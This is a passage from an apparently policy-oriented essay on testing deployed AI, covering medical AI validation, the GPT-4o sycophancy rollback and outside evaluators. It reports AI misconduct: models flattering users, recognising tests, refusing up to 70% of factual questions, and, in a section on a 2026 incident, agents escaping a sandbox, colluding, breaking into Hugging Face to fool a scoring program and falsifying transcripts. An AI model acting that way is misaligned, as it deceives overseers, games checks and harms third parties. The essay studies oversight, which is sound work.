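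Later results are mixed. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six suitable studies from 2022 to 2025, with a median loss of about 0.03 in the area under the curve (another name for the c statistic). Models trained on data from several hospitals tended to lose less. One program for finding neck fractures did badly on older trauma patients. It found the same share of fractures as before, but false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without a fracture. The study was small, so these numbers are rough. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the models lost an average of 0.12 on outside data.

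Some models are just as accurate at a new site. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model that was 96.4% accurate on its original data and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu. It also lists a handwriting and movement model whose accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on language groups left out of its training.

Part of these losses probably comes from inflated original scores, like those that Collins and colleagues produced with columns of noise, and would have appeared in any properly conducted test. But a buyer still needs to know how large the loss will be in its own hospital. Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with a larger or smaller loss, which is a strong reason to test the system locally.

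Equipment and habits also change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) from Google and the NHS tested Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 British women. The AI identified 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and was only slightly more likely to flag a healthy woman.

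The team then ran the AI silently at 12 sites in London. After about two weeks, the AI would have called back 11.3% of the women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The gap at the second service was still well above their target of no more than two percentage points.

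The AI ranked mammograms from least to most suspicious as well as before, with a c statistic of 0.98 in both studies. The threshold was wrong because the team had set it with images from around 2016. Since then, clinics had brought in newer machines, and the human readers had become more reluctant to call back healthy women. A validation that reported only the c statistic would have passed a system that flagged two to three times as many women for recall as the doctors did. The test was silent, so none of the extra women were sent recall letters.

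*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss test of one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine. With a single threshold, the AI flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It missed 2 of the 62 cancers that doctors had found on the Siemens images, and 12 of the 33 on the Philips images. With a separate threshold for the Philips machines, it still missed 8 of the 33. The team set and scored these thresholds on the same images, so results on new images might be worse. An executive at the vendor said the AI was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the weaker results on Philips images. One of the six sites changed its machine during the study. A clinic that did the same after validating an AI could easily forget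 that the validation no longer applied.

Users adapt to a system too, although the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not focused on this use. A test based on what people asked in 2024 would have included too few such conversations.

Developers also change their systems. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a comparison of two versions of a mammography AI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. One woman had a 4-millimetre invasive cancer, which the old version scored 5 and the new version 10. The update was better for her, but a clinic that had set its threshold using the old scores would have to set it again.

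Finally, someone may connect the model to new tools, which Stein and colleagues point out can expand its abilities unpredictably. A shop's chatbot might wrongly promise a refund, but if it is connected to the payment system, it can also send the money. In the British AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, the models could not have reached real people without internet access, although the institute had also switched off safeguards.

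### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. The company explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

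Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks on the combined model. The results of the automated tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests focused on what a malicious user could do, with some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it.

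Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some of them said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems. The company chose to rely on the good figures despite the unease of a few testers.

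The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

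OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the update that prompted these changes in advance, so a school counsellor who tried ChatGPT on the Wednesday and recommended it to a pupil on the Friday would probably not have known that the model had changed.

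The episode supports evaluation in use, since a weekend of ordinary conversations exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. It gives weaker support to evaluation by the deployer, because OpenAI found the fault itself, using feedback from across its whole service that no school or clinic could have seen. OpenAI could also have found the fault before release through ordinary verification, since it had a written rule against sycophancy but hadn't tested whether the model followed it.

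### Models that recognise a test

A well-chosen test can also mislead a developer if the model recognises it and behaves better than it otherwise would. For example, a model given the mailbox of an invented company may realise that it is being tested because the company has only six employees and the mailbox contains a scandal but no junk mail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the report it published with the model in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a written statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

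Monitoring ordinary use avoids part of this problem. If a model drafts a hospital's discharge letters for a month, the hospital can check the actual letters, however the model interpreted the situation. But it can find a harmful letter only after the model has written it, and nobody would want to discover through ordinary use that a model will help make a biological weapon. For rare and disastrous behaviour, an imperfect test before release is much better than none.

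Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings where researchers tested the model. But Mallen also said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

### Whether deployers can do the work

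Deployers need considerable resources to evaluate AI systems locally. A teaching hospital may have statisticians, a large archive of records and enough bargaining power to get documents from a vendor, while a rural clinic may have one part-time IT manager. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

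Even a well-staffed deployer may have too little data. Two months of screening at the London sites produced 73 cancers, too few to tell whether the AI worked equally well for different groups of women. It also takes years to find out which cancers an AI has missed. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a little local data can be valuable, which is true for large errors. Kelly and colleagues found the bad threshold in about two weeks by counting how many women the AI recommended calling back. A small clinic could do the same count, but it could not detect by itself that the AI misses slightly more cancers in one ethnic group.

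The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) requires police forces of every size in England and Wales to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has been tested before. Forces should check separately how well the tool works for groups that were scarce in the training data. For instance, a tool trained on records of domestic abuse might not work for male victims or female perpetrators.

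The College also tells forces not to judge tools that predict rare events by their accuracy. Suppose a tool has to identify the 10 people in a group of 1,000 who will commit a serious assault. A tool that identifies nobody is right about the other 990, so it is 99% accurate but useless. Forces should instead measure how many of the 10 the tool finds and how many people it flags wrongly, and weigh the harm done by each kind of mistake.

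After these tests, a few officers can try the tool on live data, as long as its outputs do not affect the public. The force has to lock the model first, so it doesn't change during the trial. The chief constable and the head of information security must both approve the tool before the force puts it to use.

A small force can get some help with this. A panel of research specialists at the College of Policing advises forces on their test plans, and universities and consultancies can run tests for them. With the panel's advice, each force doesn't have to invent its own methods, but somebody still has to supply the analysts, the data and the money. Getting access to the developer's evidence is harder. The College admits that a force that finds bias in an off-the-shelf product may be able to do little about it without the code. The force can still refuse to use the product, so it would be wise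 to test before signing a long contract.

A shared service could take over more of the work. In the London trial, software from the Royal Surrey, an NHS hospital trust, collected the mammograms, replaced the women's identities with codes and passed the images to the AI, so clinics did not each have to build their own connection. Kelly and colleagues want independent platforms that monitor performance in real time, with central oversight of whether an AI works equally well for everyone. Such a platform could combine data from many clinics and find rare failures sooner than any one clinic could alone.

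An evaluation would have to report its results separately for each site and machine. In the Swiss study, the AI with a single threshold caught 99 of the 115 cancers that doctors had found. That result might have looked acceptable to someone who did not know that the AI missed more than a third of those on the Philips machines.

Shared services would not make local testing free, and governments would probably have to pay for some of them. But deployers' lack of capacity is a better reason to help them test than to let them skip it. A company that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements can reasonably go without local testing. A clinic should not let a cancer-screening AI decide which women to call back if it cannot test the AI on its own patients or have someone else do so.

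## Whether outside evaluators find what developers miss

Supporters of external evaluation often cite outside tests in which a system did worse than in the developer's own. Outsiders usually change several things at once. They may use new data, spend more time or ask a different question, and a developer who did the same might have got the same result. In a few cases, insiders and outsiders have both published findings on the same system, so readers can work out roughly where the difference came from.

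### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic told hospitals to expect a c statistic between 0.76 and 0.83.

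*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, using past records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's c statistic was 0.63, not much better than guessing.

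With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of all sepsis cases. Doctors also caught most of the 843 without help. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have improved treatment for 7% of the patients with sepsis.

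University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between Epic's results and the university's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to Medicare's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

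Michigan had new patients and asked a different question, and the question probably mattered a great deal. Epic could have asked it too, since it knew when clinicians had intervened. But a hospital has a stronger reason to ask, because it gains nothing from a warning about a patient doctors are already treating. Michigan was one of Epic's customers, so certifiers would call this a second-party evaluation.

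A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested the tool more strictly. The tool's c statistic was 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture.

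These results are now mostly of historical interest, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions side by side at four health systems, including Michigan, between 2023 and 2025.

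| Version | Who tested it | Patients | c statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 405,000 encounters, used for both development and validation | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 38,455 hospital stays | 0.63 |
| 1 | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 227,091 encounters | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 227,091 encounters | 0.82–0.92 |

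The first author of the 2021 study that embarrassed Epic also led the 2026 study that broadly confirmed the company's figures, so a new tester doesn't automatically get a worse result. Location also matters, since version 1 did poorly at one health system and quite well at another when the same researchers used the same definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar spread in earlier outside tests of version 1, from 0.47 to 0.83.

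The outside evaluators still learned things about version 2 that a buyer could not have learned from Epic's c statistic. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Staff would also have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The real performance may be a little worse than the study suggests, because doctors could see the alerts and may have ordered the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

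In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1. Even when an outside evaluator finds a serious weakness and the developer responds with a better product, some hospitals may not switch to it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside evaluators of frontier models often examine the developer's argument instead of repeating its tests. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to carry out sabotage that later contributed to a catastrophe. The company gave METR the full text, some internal evidence and a draft of its internal review. METR then questioned Anthropic's staff over about two months.

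METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. Anthropic had based this conclusion on three general claims. METR accepted the first, that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks. It mostly accepted the other two, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

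Models like Opus 4 reason in text before they answer, and Anthropic argued that a model with bad intentions would reveal them in that text or elsewhere. METR's main objection was that training might teach a model to act on a bad goal without ever writing about it. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make good behaviour in Anthropic's tests less reassuring. METR added that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or corrupt another model's training data.

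An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime.

An outside evaluator can prompt a developer to correct its own claims. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised Opus 4 for what it wrote in its reasoning. A model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. Anthropic answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

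METR could not have discovered this alone, because it did not have the training records. Anthropic had the records but did not revise its first answer until somebody outside the company asked for details. In this case, persistent questioning led to the discovery. A sceptical colleague could have done the same, so the episode also supports the bank regulators' idea of effective challenge within a company.

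When METR agreed with Anthropic, it relied partly on information from the company that it could not fully check. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, although these mattered to its view of what the model could do. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list, to find out whether they would give the same answers. By publication, it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

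METR published four more reviews in 2026, covering all or part of three later Anthropic reports. In the most recent, it again accepted a low risk rating but doubted one of the steps that led to it. The agreement may mean that Anthropic assesses itself well, or that two groups who read the same evidence tend to reach the same conclusion.

Outsiders seem to get more definite results when they attack a system than when they review an argument. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. According to the broadcaster CNA, METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot in July and August 2026. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

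### Tests by a competitor and by a government

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models using tests they had developed for their own. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with simulated requests for harmful help more readily than Claude did. It also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. These refusals avoided many mistakes but made the models less useful to someone who wanted an answer.

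Each company brought tests that reflected its own concerns. This is a benefit of a new tester, but it may be temporary, because a company can adopt its competitor's tests and run them itself next time. The exchange is also hard to use to compare insiders with outsiders, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's, and neither published matching internal results that would show which findings were new to the developer.

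A clearer case came from CAISI, the American government's laboratory. In 2025 its researchers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

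CAISI found flaws that OpenAI's capable security staff had missed in the same product. Nobody needed to argue about definitions, as Epic and Michigan did. The case cannot show whether CAISI's people were better placed to find the flaws or were simply the next to look. Another OpenAI team with the same skills and the same number of weeks might have found them too.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Many copies of each model ran as agents, working through tasks on their own in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

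Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, found what the developer, OpenAI, had missed. It stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of its data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents might be the attacker, and it said so publicly a day later.

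OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier, according to its technical report of 26 August. In May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, made repairs, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

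OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. The company's monitoring was inadequate in other ways, but it worked in these instances. Someone saw the warning and either decided to continue or didn't pass it to a person who would have understood it. An outside evaluator might have interpreted the alerts differently, but would have needed to see them in June and have the authority to stop the run.

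OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation on 21 July, saying that the models had become fixated on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face to steal the solutions. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid anything. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July.

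METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. On the first two visits, they also had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The additional transcripts led them to expand and revise their report.

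The researchers matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, then followed the agents' reasoning to see why they had joined in. They also picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. It also suggests a different motive from the one OpenAI had given. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They wrongly inferred that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the answers honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face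 mainly to learn how the program worked so they could fool it.

The distinction matters because a company can lock away answers to keep them from being stolen, but if its models will break into another business to disguise how they got their results, it also has to question the results of its other tests. OpenAI's August report mentions attempts to trick the scoring program but still presents the break-in chiefly as a search for solutions.

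The two accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications, apparently trial runs, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may have been describing different records, but a reader cannot tell from their reports.

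OpenAI had all of METR's data from the start, a great deal more that METR never saw, and more staff and time. New data and extra time therefore can't explain why METR gave a different account of the motive. The new investigators and the questions they chose are a better explanation, which makes this the strongest published case for bringing in outsiders. METR also reported that the agents' instructions had told them to solve each task only by the intended method. OpenAI's report omitted these instructions, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

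Still, METR's evidence on motive is weaker than its evidence on numbers. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of what they were doing. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR could not rule out that the model had sometimes deliberately misled the investigators.

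OpenAI found things that METR could not have found. It searched the records of past training runs, which were outside METR's remit, and discovered that training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating. In one run that helped to produce the main model, agents passed each other serious unauthorised information increasingly often as training went on. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many of these tasks may be impossible, so the test itself had pushed the agents towards cheating. Understanding why the break-in happened requires both reports.

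### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

People tend to publish comparisons between outside evaluators' results and developers' when they are interesting. A hospital that tests a sepsis alert and gets the same figure as the vendor may never write it up, so the published record probably makes outsiders look more useful than they are. But frontier developers decide which outsiders to invite and what they can examine, and may remove confidential details before publication. That probably keeps some embarrassing findings out of the record and makes outsiders look less useful than they are. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

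Faults that developers miss are also easier to notice than faults that outside evaluators miss. When OpenAI overlooks a security flaw and CAISI finds it, both organisations can say so publicly. But a developer may later quietly fix a fault that an outside evaluator overlooked, and the public never learns that the evaluator had a chance to catch it.

Developers certainly do find faults that outsiders miss, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic did with its unfiltered contractor chats.

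Above all, none of these cases was a controlled experiment, and there may be no controlled comparison of internal and external evaluators. Almost any second review of a complicated system will find something, so crediting outside evaluators for their findings requires knowing what a second review by insiders would have found.

### A study that would help

A suitable study might take 30 AI systems that hospitals and companies are about to start using. Three teams would examine each one separately: the developer's usual testers, a second team from the same developer that had not worked on the system, and an outside team. All three would get the same data, access, budget and number of weeks. Judges who did not know which team had reported a fault would decide whether it was real and how serious it was.

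Suppose that the usual testers find 20 real faults in a system. The second internal team finds 15, including two that the usual testers missed. The outside team also finds 15, including five that the usual testers missed. The second internal team's result shows that any second look would find roughly two new faults, so the benefit of using outsiders is about three. Without that comparison, one would credit the outsiders with all five.

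The same figures give a rough estimate of how many faults everybody missed. The outside team found ten of the 20 faults on the first list, or half. If it also found half of all the other faults, its 15 faults are half of the total, which would be about 30. The usual testers and the outside team found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two teams' chances of finding a fault are unrelated, but some faults are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone.

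The organisers could check the estimate by planting some faults themselves, since they would know how many there were. The planted faults would have to be subtle. Anthropic had used planted faults to test its methods for auditing models, and METR objected that these were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that the methods could find rarer or better hidden ones. The organisers should also count false alarms, and follow each system for a year to see which faults that no team had reported appeared in use.

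Frontier models would be harder to study this way because there are few of them. A developer could instead make several versions of one model, plant different faults in each, and assign the versions to teams at random. It would have to give the outside teams access to everything its own staff can see, and agree in advance to publish the results even if the outside teams found more of the faults. A fourth team with only an ordinary customer's account would show how much the outside teams' success depended on that access.

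## What access outside evaluators need and who controls it

METR's researchers could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave them the agents' transcripts, and they revised their report when OpenAI gave them more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, leaving much for developers and evaluators to negotiate.

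### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a developer claims that its new model won't help criminals break into a power company and doesn't sabotage the code it writes for the developer's staff. How far an evaluator can check these claims depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see.

Anyone with an account can test the finished product by asking it for help with a break-in. One harmful answer proves that the safeguards can fail, but refusals prove much less. If the model refuses 3,000 requests, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind, because a model that complied with one in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of refusing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evaluator still could not rule out a secret phrase that makes the model comply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et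 al., 2024) argues that queries alone are a poor way to find such rare failures or to explain a model's answers, and that auditors should also be able to examine and retrain the model and read how its developer built and tested it.

Private evaluators, like CAISI, can sometimes test a version of a model without safeguards to measure what it could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, to work through their own biological scenarios. They scored how much it would help a novice and someone with their own expertise. Such a test can support the claim that a model is able to plan a break-in, but it doesn't measure how hard the released version's safeguards are to defeat. A model that deliberately does badly on the test will also look harmless.

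To catch a model doing badly on purpose, evaluators want to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. If the model writes that it will give a wrong answer to seem weak, the evaluator has good evidence that the test understates its ability. A chain of thought that shows no bad intent is weaker evidence, because a model might act on a bad aim without writing about it. METR raised this objection to Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. So the evaluator still could not conclude that the model's code is free of sabotage.

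With access to the weights, evaluators can study the model's internal workings or train it further themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's statement that it could not reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples). Evaluators can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. If they find that a model started cheating halfway through, they can look at what the training was rewarding at that point. But evaluators cannot learn from the weights whether the developer's staff review the code that the model writes.

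Fine-tuning a large model also takes equipment that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, and changed the fine-tuning process after reading their comments.

An evaluator could learn from documents and logs what the company and its models have been doing, for example that an agent tried to get round a restriction in March and that nobody looked at the alert until May. For one review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Such records cannot prove that there were no other incidents, because they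 cover only what the company wrote down and handed over.

Interviews can fill some of those gaps. An engineer might mention an undocumented practice, such as the team switching off a monitor whenever it slows training. This would be good evidence that staff depart from the written procedure. But an engineer's sincere belief that the model is honest is weak evidence that it is, because a model good at hiding sabotage would fool the engineer too.

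An evaluator measuring hacking ability may need only a few weeks of access to the model without its safeguards. Checking the claim about sabotage requires nearly everything on this list, and that claim concerns the model's use inside the company, where outsiders have had the least access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Developers used to have final approval over what evaluators published about unreleased models. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, testers had to submit publications for written approval, and everything they produced with an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI said it checked publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. It approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5.

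In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

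Ten days later, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
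- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove some details, and the evaluators can challenge the removals in public.
- The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

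Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. For example, if METR found a way round Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic might require it to redact the description of the method. METR could still publish its conclusion that the monitoring was weak and object that the redaction went too far. Readers could not judge who was right, but they would know that METR considered the missing information important.

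Even METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of model architecture. Those details could matter for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, and a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR would have to detect such a change through tests or take Anthropic's word that there had been none.

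The lower tiers are much closer to the old arrangement. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by firms new to this work while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. An inexperienced evaluator probably makes more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them by publishing a reply.

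### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The terms differ a good deal between organisations.

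| Assessor | What it examines | Size or length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information |
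| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | A continuing collaboration | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the organisation's work into four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke models to try it, whether models try it when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether their reasoning would reveal the attempt. Each question requires different evidence. The team needs checkpoints and training data to answer the question about training, and records of what the models did for OpenAI's staff to answer the one about internal use.

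OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule for information from employees is stricter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes terms under which Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was offline for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also makes an honest employee's account much less useful when OpenAI controls the only other evidence.

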